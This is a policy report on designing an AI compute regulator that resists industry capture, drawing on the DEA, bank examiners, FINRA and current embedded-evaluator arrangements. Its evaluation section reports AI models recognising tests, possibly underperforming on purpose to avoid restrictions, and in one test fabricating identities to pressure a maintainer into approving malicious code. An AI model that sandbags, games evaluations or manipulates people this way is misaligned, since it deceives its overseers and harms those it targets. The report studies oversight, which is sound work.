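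The West Virginia attorney general's office obtained about 2,200 pages of DEA records on opioid quotas for 2010 to 2016. Most of the outside comments came from manufacturers that wanted higher quotas and often gave no reason beyond customer demand. *DEA's Failure to Combat Diversion Cost Lives* (West Virginia Attorney General, 2020) compares the DEA's quotas, including those for oxycodone, with the FDA's forecasts and the demand the FDA later observed. The office had sued the DEA over its quotas, so it was not a neutral party.

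| Year | FDA forecast (kg) | Final DEA quota (kg) | Observed demand (kg) | Quota divided by demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 64,346 | 105,500 | 67,083 | 1.6 |
| 2011 | 75,516 | 98,000 | 69,651 | 1.4 |
| 2012 | 74,614 | 105,200 | 66,728 | 1.6 |
| 2013 | 66,731 | 153,750 | 59,337 | 2.6 |
| 2014 | 59,337 | 149,375 | 58,115 | 2.6 |
| 2015 | 57,071 | 141,375 | 58,703 | 2.4 |

Part of the gap is legitimate, since the quota also covers exports and reserve stocks. From 2013 the DEA added a further 25 per cent in case of a natural disaster or similar disruption. But adding 25 per cent to the FDA's forecast for 2013 gives about 83,400 kilograms, little more than half of the actual quota. In an internal summary, the DEA justified part of that year's increase by citing "sales data as provided by the manufacturer".

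The 2010 decision suggests how the quota became so high. A DEA summary cited the FDA's estimate that demand would grow by 12.2 per cent, and the DEA raised the quota by the same percentage. This brought it to 105,500 kilograms, while the FDA's forecast was 64,346 kilograms. The DEA seems to have applied a reasonable growth rate to a baseline that was already much too high. A compute authority could make the same mistake if it debated the growth rate every year but never rechecked the previous year's allowance.

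Information dependence does not explain this well, because the DEA had accurate forecasts from the FDA and often preferred the companies' figures. For oxycodone and hydrocodone, another common opioid, the FDA's forecasts missed the later figures by less than 6 per cent on average, while the DEA's quotas missed by more than 75 per cent. The head of the FDA wrote to ask how the DEA set its quotas, but the West Virginia investigators found no sign of a reply.

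The same table weakens the claim in the West Virginia report's title, at least for the total quota. Sales were far below the quota, so the quota was probably not limiting them. A quota equal to the FDA's forecast would have cut sales by about 3 or 4 per cent in 2010 and 2015 and not at all in the years between. To reduce addiction, the DEA would have had to estimate how much of the demand was illegitimate and set the quota below demand. The FDA's model did not provide such an estimate, because it projected past sales forward. Similarly, an authority could not determine how much compute is safe from an accurate forecast of how much developers want.

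### Why the DEA did not check

GAO found that the DEA's quota unit was overstretched and had no written procedures for setting quotas. The DEA received over 3,000 quota applications in 2012. In late 2014 it was still trying to hire two more scientists to bring the unit up to eight, which would have left about 375 applications for each. The DEA trained new staff partly with presentations it had prepared for industry, and it did not systematically check its quota database. GAO estimated that 44 per cent of the 2011 records and 10 per cent of the 2012 records contained errors.

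West Virginia investigators asked the DEA for all documents showing how it had allowed for diversion and received no formula or calculation. The DEA withheld 178 pages, so this evidence would be inconclusive alone. But GAO separately reached a similar result, and DEA officials confirmed that they relied only on the law and regulations.

Money does not seem to have been the main obstacle to hiring. Fees from companies and individuals who handle controlled drugs pay for the quota office, and the law requires the DEA to set the fees high enough to recover its costs. Officials told GAO that suitable candidates had failed background checks or turned down offers. *Debunking the Myths of Controlled Substance Quotas*, an article in Pharmacy Times, defends the process as "a scientific and mathematical exercise" under rules that have not kept up with the number of applications. The workload was heavy,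 but a busy office needs written procedures even more.

GAO was investigating the opposite complaint, that slow quota decisions were causing drug shortages. Manufacturers blamed quotas for 7 of 40 shortages between January 2010 and June 2013. GAO could not confirm this, but it found that the DEA had missed its deadline for proposing quotas every year from 2001 to 2014. DEA officials suspected that some companies reported false shortages to obtain more quota. In 2012 they released more of the amphetamine quota early to see whether companies would still report shortages, but nobody tracked the results.

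Since 2018, the DEA has had to take diversion into account explicitly when it sets quotas. For 2020 it subtracted known thefts and seizures from the quotas for five opioids. The West Virginia attorney general's office objected that these records miss pills that doctors prescribed legally but too freely. The DEA has also begun to collect more data from manufacturers, but Brookings (2026) notes that the new rule sets no standard for how the data should affect any allocation. A compute authority could easily do the same, asking developers for new figures each year without a standard for how they should affect allowances.

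The DEA also limits each plant's stock of a drug to a percentage of the plant's recent sales. Brookings' *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* explains that a new generic manufacturer may therefore be unable to hold enough material to make what its quota allows. The rule is meant to prevent theft, but it also protects established firms, whether or not any of them asked for it.

### Examiners who work inside banks

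The Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks through teams of examiners who may spend years on one bank, often working in its offices. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, invited David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study how its supervisors dealt with risks to the whole financial system (Beim 2014, Senate testimony).

Beim's team interviewed New York Fed staff and reported three related problems. Many supervisors deferred too much to banks, so they looked less hard for problems and followed up less forcefully on those they found. Staff also wanted consensus before acting, which slowed decisions and discouraged people from raising doubts. And because banks controlled the information, examiners feared that a bank would tell them less if they were tough on it.

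One supervisor told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation without giving a reason, and he refused.

This evidence consists of staff opinions, so it cannot show how many decisions deference changed. It is still fairly credible, because the regulator commissioned the study and the people criticising its culture worked there. None of the three problems requires a bribe or a job offer. They fit cultural capture, but the fear of losing information is also a rational response to information dependence.

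The report recommended encouraging open disagreement and hiring experts who would speak up, even if some proved disruptive. An earlier study by Beim had advised examiners to begin with each bank's strategy for making money and ask what risks it would create. Beim testified that this advice had significantly changed examinations. For AI, an evaluator could start with the product a developer needs to sell next year and ask which tests would hinder its sale.

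The New York Fed may not have changed enough. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings and sued after the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. According to CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014), news reports based on the recordings suggested that the old culture had survived, which the New York Fed strongly denied. A judge dismissed the lawsuit because the whistleblower law covered reports of a possible breach of a law or regulation, and Segarra's dispute with her superiors concerned advisory guidance.

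Resident examiners can talk to the people who take a bank's risks and notice when their account differs from the official one, while visiting examiners mostly see what the bank has prepared. In the MAX case, the FAA was too distant from the engineers, and its "limited involvement" left it unaware of how MCAS worked. Pulling examiners out of banks could leave bank regulators similarly uninformed. Whether to keep reviewers on site is also a question for the outside evaluators who now work inside some AI companies.

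Stronger legal powers would not fully remove examiners' fear of losing information. Bank examiners already had a legal right to a bank's records, but that right is of little use when an examiner doesn't know which record to ask for, something a friendly employee might have told them. A regulator can reduce the pressure by having resident examiners collect facts and colleagues at headquarters decide what to do about them. The bank would then have less reason to punish the resident for an unwelcome decision, though it might still do so.

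Rotation keeps resident examiners from growing too close to a firm, and staggering the moves preserves some of what they have learned. If a compute authority placed three evaluators at each of five developers for three-year terms and moved one person at each site every year, two who knew the developer would always remain. The newcomer would also bring experience from a rival, which would help with technical questions but make confidentiality harder to maintain.

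### What independent technical staff would have needed

More staff would have helped the FAA and the DEA most. A compute authority should find it easier to hire enough people, because it would assess about 15 models a year rather than 3,000 applications. If three people spent four months on each model, the authority would need 15 full-time evaluators. At salaries of $1 million each, they would cost $15 million, a tenth of a $150 million budget. They would still have nothing as useful as the DEA's prescription data, because no outside company records what an unreleased model can do.

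Officials with more authority can set aside experts' conclusions. FAA managers could overrule their engineers, and the DEA could ignore the FDA's forecasts without explaining why. To limit this, a compute authority could have its chief scientist publish a recommended allowance before the director decides, and require the director to give written reasons for departing from it. If the DEA had been required to explain any oxycodone quota more than 25 per cent above the FDA's forecast, it would have had to do so in all six years from 2010 to 2015.

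The chief scientist should also have a fixed term, because a scientist whom the director could dismiss at will might recommend only what the director wants to hear. However, a fixed term would make it hard to remove a chief scientist with poor judgement.

FAA engineers needed to hear about the change to MCAS when Boeing made it. Evaluators at a compute authority would similarly need to see the record of changes to a model, and to speak to a developer's researchers without a manager present. The authority could also give the developer's employees a confidential way to contact it, as the 2020 law does for members of a manufacturer's unit.

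Protection for dissent has to cover differences of judgement, since most disputes over a compute allowance would not involve breaking the law. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews. A compute authority could adopt a similar procedure, keep anyone involved in the dispute from setting the dissenter's pay, and put the dissent in the public docket with any secrets removed.

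Such a procedure could also be abused. An evaluator who wanted a job at a developer might file a dissent arguing that the allowance was too strict, and repeated dissents could hold up every decision. A dissent should therefore guarantee a review by someone outside the chain of command, but it should not be a veto. If the review had a two-week limit, a dissent could not delay a decision for long.

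## How outside evaluators of frontier AI get their information today

Outside evaluators of frontier AI mostly have no legal right to the information they need, unlike the FAA and the New York Fed, which had that right even if they did not always know what to ask for. A developer decides which models evaluators may see and for how long, and it often has a say in what they publish.

### What governments can see

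The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government, sometimes before release, but it depends on developers agreeing to the tests. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access future models (Research Professional News). The committee proposed that the government publicly name developers who did not submit models for testing (Wired-Gov). Ministers mostly left this arrangement unchanged. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark answered for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In May 2026, after another question in which an MP called the voluntary commitments insufficient, a minister began the reply in the same way (Westminster Brief).

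In November 2026 another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took up the matter. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or have any effect if its assessment differs from the company's. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework and makes recommendations on each. The gaps include the lack of statutory powers to access models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of a power to stop deployment.

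British powers would be limited because, as the committee notes, most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A law could make testing a condition of sale in Britain, which would give the institute some leverage over models that companies want to sell there, but little over a model that a laboratory in California keeps in-house.

The American government has more leverage. The voluntary framework that the White House has declined to publish stems from a June 2026 executive order that called for government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's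 request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

A compute authority would need access much earlier than a month before release, because by then the developer has already used the compute.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that these tests miss harm a model can do earlier, while only the company's own staff are using it. They also miss the company's procedures, even though much of the risk depends on them. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, gave the example of an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, a problem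 that arose long before any final test would have taken place.

The alternative is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive this access. Anthropic compared the team to resident bank examiners. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

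A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's agreement.

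| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their developer's controls | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's risk staff have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
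| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about internal-only models |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. All three evaluators may tell the public how redactions affected their work, so readers can at least give less weight to conclusions whose evidence is missing. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is part of the organisation being assessed.

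METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR chooses its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The possibility of a sale makes Goodfire an awkward choice of assessor, even if it never sells.

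Many researchers were disappointed because OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

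By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will be much like the one Gujarat's plants had before the trial.

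### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and this study is the best evidence on how outside evaluators' access works. Its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people worked on the study, holding around fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

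METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since a slowdown would try to prevent rivals from speeding up, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of that evidence.

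*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how a developer's public statement can differ from what it knows. It describes two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

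The public and private versions are both consistent with honest uncertainty, but an official who read only the public one would have been more reassured than the private one justified. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

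METR has been willing to criticise its host. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic, but it is weak evidence about vetoes in general, because the public would not normally hear of a review that a company had blocked.

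Developers have little financial influence over METR. It is funded by donations, including from the UK AI Security Institute, and accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free use of their models. Developers have more influence through their control over access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and halfway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

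One member of the METR team also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

METR also relies on good faith. In 2025 it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by the company's models and obtained further non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation. It warned that it had to assume good faith behind many claims, and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review (METR, 2025). A compute authority would have to plan for such a developer, because companies would have far more to lose from the authority's decisions than from a critical review.

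### Measuring training compute

An official who can see the right records can measure training compute in two ways. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips average 40 per cent of their peak, the run uses about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That percentage is the least certain figure. The total would be 2.3 × 10^26 at 30 per cent and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50 per cent. The higher total is 1.67 times the lower, a difference slightly larger than a year of growth at 0.2 OOM a year.

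The second method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. During the main stage of training, a standard language model performs about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of text. About two of these operations process the token, and four calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model that uses 1 trillion parameters for each token and trains on 50 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If a developer's hardware records gave 3.1 × 10^26 and its model records gave 3 × 10^26, an official could be fairly confident of both. This method is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because much of the compute goes to the model's attempts at tasks, which vary in number and length.

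Without the developer's help, an official could check only part of this, using chip sales, cloud bills and electricity readings. If each of the 100,000 chips needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, the site will draw about 140 megawatts. That is too much to hide from a grid operator, but electricity readings don't show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.

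Outside records therefore give a loose upper limit on the computation a run used. A developer that ran 500,000 such chips for a year at the same efficiency could have performed 6.3 × 10^27 operations, about 20 times as many as the run in the example. To find out what the largest run used, an inspector would need the developer's logs of which job ran on which chips. The inspector could add up the jobs and compare the total with the power and chip records. The match would have to be close, because if the logs accounted for 95 per cent of the chips' time, the missing 5 per cent could conceal a second run as large as the first.

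METR has come closest to this kind of inspection. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which includes training compute in each area of Anthropic's research. The data let METR rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews, and the public did not get the figures because Anthropic regards compute as commercially sensitive.

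### Why capability is harder to measure

Compute estimates based on the same logs should differ little between inspectors, but evaluators testing the same model may get very different scores if they choose different set-ups.

Results from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, show how much the set-up can change a model's score. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the first result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard set-up, so the ranking of the two models depends on which Astra score is used. If a law reduced a developer's compute allowance once its model passed 80 per cent, OpenAI would have a strong reason to insist on the standard set-up,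 while a regulator worried about what skilled users could do with the model would prefer the adapted one.

Estimates of trends also depend on the analysis. In METR's main estimate, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analytic choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. A compute authority would hardly need to react to a figure of 1.1 but might want to cut allowances sharply at 2.9. Developers could defend the lower figure without saying anything false.

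Evaluators need longer tasks as models improve. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. METR estimates that it doubles every 3.6 months. Evaluators also have to find out how long each new task takes a person. If 50 new tasks took a skilled person 100 hours each, timing one person on each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. At the current pace, models would reach a time horizon of 100 hours in about seven months.

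Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, which makes safeguards particularly hard to judge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the tests. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

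Today developers have a commercial reason to get high scores, because customers compare models. Outside evaluators therefore worry mostly about exaggerated scores, and developers usually help them get the best out of a model. If a compute limit tightened as models improved, the ratchet effect would make developers want low scores, at least on the tests used to set the limit. A developer could quietly lower its scores by helping evaluators less, or it could make a model underperform on purpose. A model might also underperform by itself if it had learned that good results led to restrictions. Evaluators could not distinguish either kind of underperformance from a real lack of ability by looking at the scores alone.

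The two motives partly offset each other for a model on sale, since a developer would find it hard to advertise a skill to customers while denying it to a regulator. An authority could make use of this by collecting what developers tell customers and investors. This check doesn't exist for internal models. The closest substitute is evidence of how the company's own staff use the model, which is poor. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

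### What in-house testing can establish

The UK institute is the best example of in-house evaluation capacity in a government. By its own account in 2025, it had about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. Ministers also use the results it publishes. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) cited the institute's measurements to Parliament in September, saying that every five months since late 2024, frontier models had become able to reliably handle cyber tasks twice as long, and that the latest models were well above that trend.

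On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practice attacks. This one imitated a well-defended company and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

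A public body ran this test itself, and the result is strong evidence of what the models can do. It is weaker evidence about real attacks, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, so the institute has shown that it can confirm a high rating. A compute authority would worry more about a developer that rated its model too low, and the result is weaker evidence that the institute would catch one.

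Running a test is cheap: at $168 a run, 100 runs would cost less than $17,000. Building one is harder, and even a good test may soon become too easy. In April, a model had only just beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, the two newest models both always succeeded on the institute's hardest range, so it could no longer be used to tell which was better at breaking in.

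Testing dangerous models also creates risks. Narayan told Parliament that the institute was among the organisations that had reported incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. In one of the institute's tests, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. A regulator with its own laboratory would need to contain the models it tested at least as well as the developers do.

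Even a well-equipped laboratory depends on the developer for its material. The institute ran its December test with the models' safeguards off, something outsiders can rarely arrange without the developer. A compute authority would need a legal right to at least the following:

- a list of every model in training or in internal use, with the date on which staff could first use it;
- the logs of compute for each run;
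- saved versions of each model without safeguards, and the means to run them securely;
- conversations with any employee, without the company's approval or presence.

The first item matters most because including internal models changes estimates of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz writes that a single jump with no lasting change of pace could explain the released Anthropic models alone, but that the internal models make this explanation untenable. METR drew a weaker conclusion, finding lasting acceleration more plausible when it included the internal models. Brinsa counts the dates when models became available to most of Anthropic's staff among the most useful facts in METR's study. However, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

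If a developer uses each model internally for four months before releasing it, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, its best internal model would have slightly more than twice the time horizon of its best released one. A regulator that tested only released models would base next year's allowance on capabilities the developer had already surpassed.

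## Expert interviews and competing designs for an AI regulator

A regulator could demand to see internal models only if a law gave it that right, and companies have been trying to influence AI law for years. In early 2024 Wei and colleagues asked people who work on AI policy how companies try to do this. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers published designs for the body that would regulate them.

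### What experts feared in 2024

Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, and four with European experts. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Wei showed interviewees a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

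| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
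| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Agenda-setting includes choosing the measures that officials use. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A compute authority that debated how to count efficiency gains would often be in that position. The staffer also said that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme regulation less likely. Companies help pay for some of those experts' posts, so the interviews can't show whether the experts moderate policy because of their knowledge or their funding.

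Most interviewees worried that industry would obtain weak regulation or none. One described attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One of the three doubted that developers were trying to do this, because their models were not yet commercially successful. That reason no longer holds, at least for Anthropic, which had made a profit for two consecutive quarters by September 2026, when *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticised its plans.

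Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funding from outside industry, stricter ethics rules and better access for civil society. One interviewee thought the period before officials draft a proposal might matter most, which fits the record of industry's early contacts with the EPA. Most interviewees doubted that transparency alone would be enough, and many saw no targeted remedy for cultural capture.

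The sample was small and not random, so the difference between 10 interviews and 9 is not meaningful. Experts picked channels from a list, and the ones they picked most often may not be the ones that change decisions most. Nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the experts had seen companies lobby legislators but not deal with a regulator. Most did not think American AI policy had already been captured.

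### How FINRA works

Several of the 2026 designs copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbroking firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its industry, usually under a government supervisor. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that firms have to join FINRA and that its rules bind them with the force of law. A firm can appeal against a decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court. The SEC can also delete or add to FINRA's rules. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with any member firm, and 10 governors from the industry.

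Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas accepts that Congress could instead give a government agency the same high salaries and quick procedures, but points out that it has never done so.

FINRA's record is mixed at best. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. FINRA's former enforcement chief Brad Bennett has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG, which advises law firms in securities cases and so may be inclined to find fault, thought at least 13 firms deserved it.

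None of this shows how a government agency would have treated the same firms. But the SEC had the power to change FINRA's rules, so if FINRA was too lenient, the SEC tolerated it. A majority of public governors may not be enough either. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy mention concern about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually turns away from public priorities.

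### The designs of 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA-style standards body in July 2026. Leading developers would pay for it, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models about 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

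Thomas had proposed such a body in April and published a more detailed design two weeks after Hassabis. Any company with a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP would have to join. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and only the board could remove its members. Models would have to pass safety tests even if only the developer's staff used them. The supervisor, built from the part of the Commerce Department that now tests AI models, could require the body to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and could write its own if the body's response was inadequate.

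Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a government agency instead. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, took the FAA as a model, which is a little awkward given how much of the 737 MAX's certification the FAA left to Boeing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that Amodei's agency could block a model's release from its first day. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

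- Developers would have to assess risks.
- Outsiders would test and audit them.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside each company.
- A speed limit would restrict the use of AI to improve AI.
- The government would pace the frontier as a whole.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the government could block a training run as well as a release, following a defined procedure so that its decisions would not be arbitrary or secret. In September Amodei had suggested two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. One was to limit the compute developers use for research on making models more capable, and the other was to stop models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei now prefers the second because it rewards developers for making models safer. That design would not require anyone to set compute allowances.

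The White House considered a regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, in Chinese) adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

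On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In late September, the companies had not settled its enforcement powers or membership, and were still discussing whether it should test models itself.

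| | Who pays | Who governs | Who sees the models | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Leading developers | A board with independent experts | The body, at first only if developers agree | A federal supervisor |
| Thomas's self-regulator | Companies that provide compute | A board with an independent majority | Its own examiners, including internal models | A federal supervisor, then the courts |
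| Amodei's agency | Congress would decide | Officials | The agency or testers it licenses, and embedded evaluators | The president and the courts |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Presumably its members | People its founders choose | Undecided | No government body |

The candidates discussed for the Standards Authority show how small the field is. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and also advises the US government's AI testing centre. The working group had not approached everyone on its list, but if both accepted, the Authority would be taking advice from the head of an evaluator it might certify as an auditor and from a board member of a foundation linked to a company it would oversee.

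### Boards and levies

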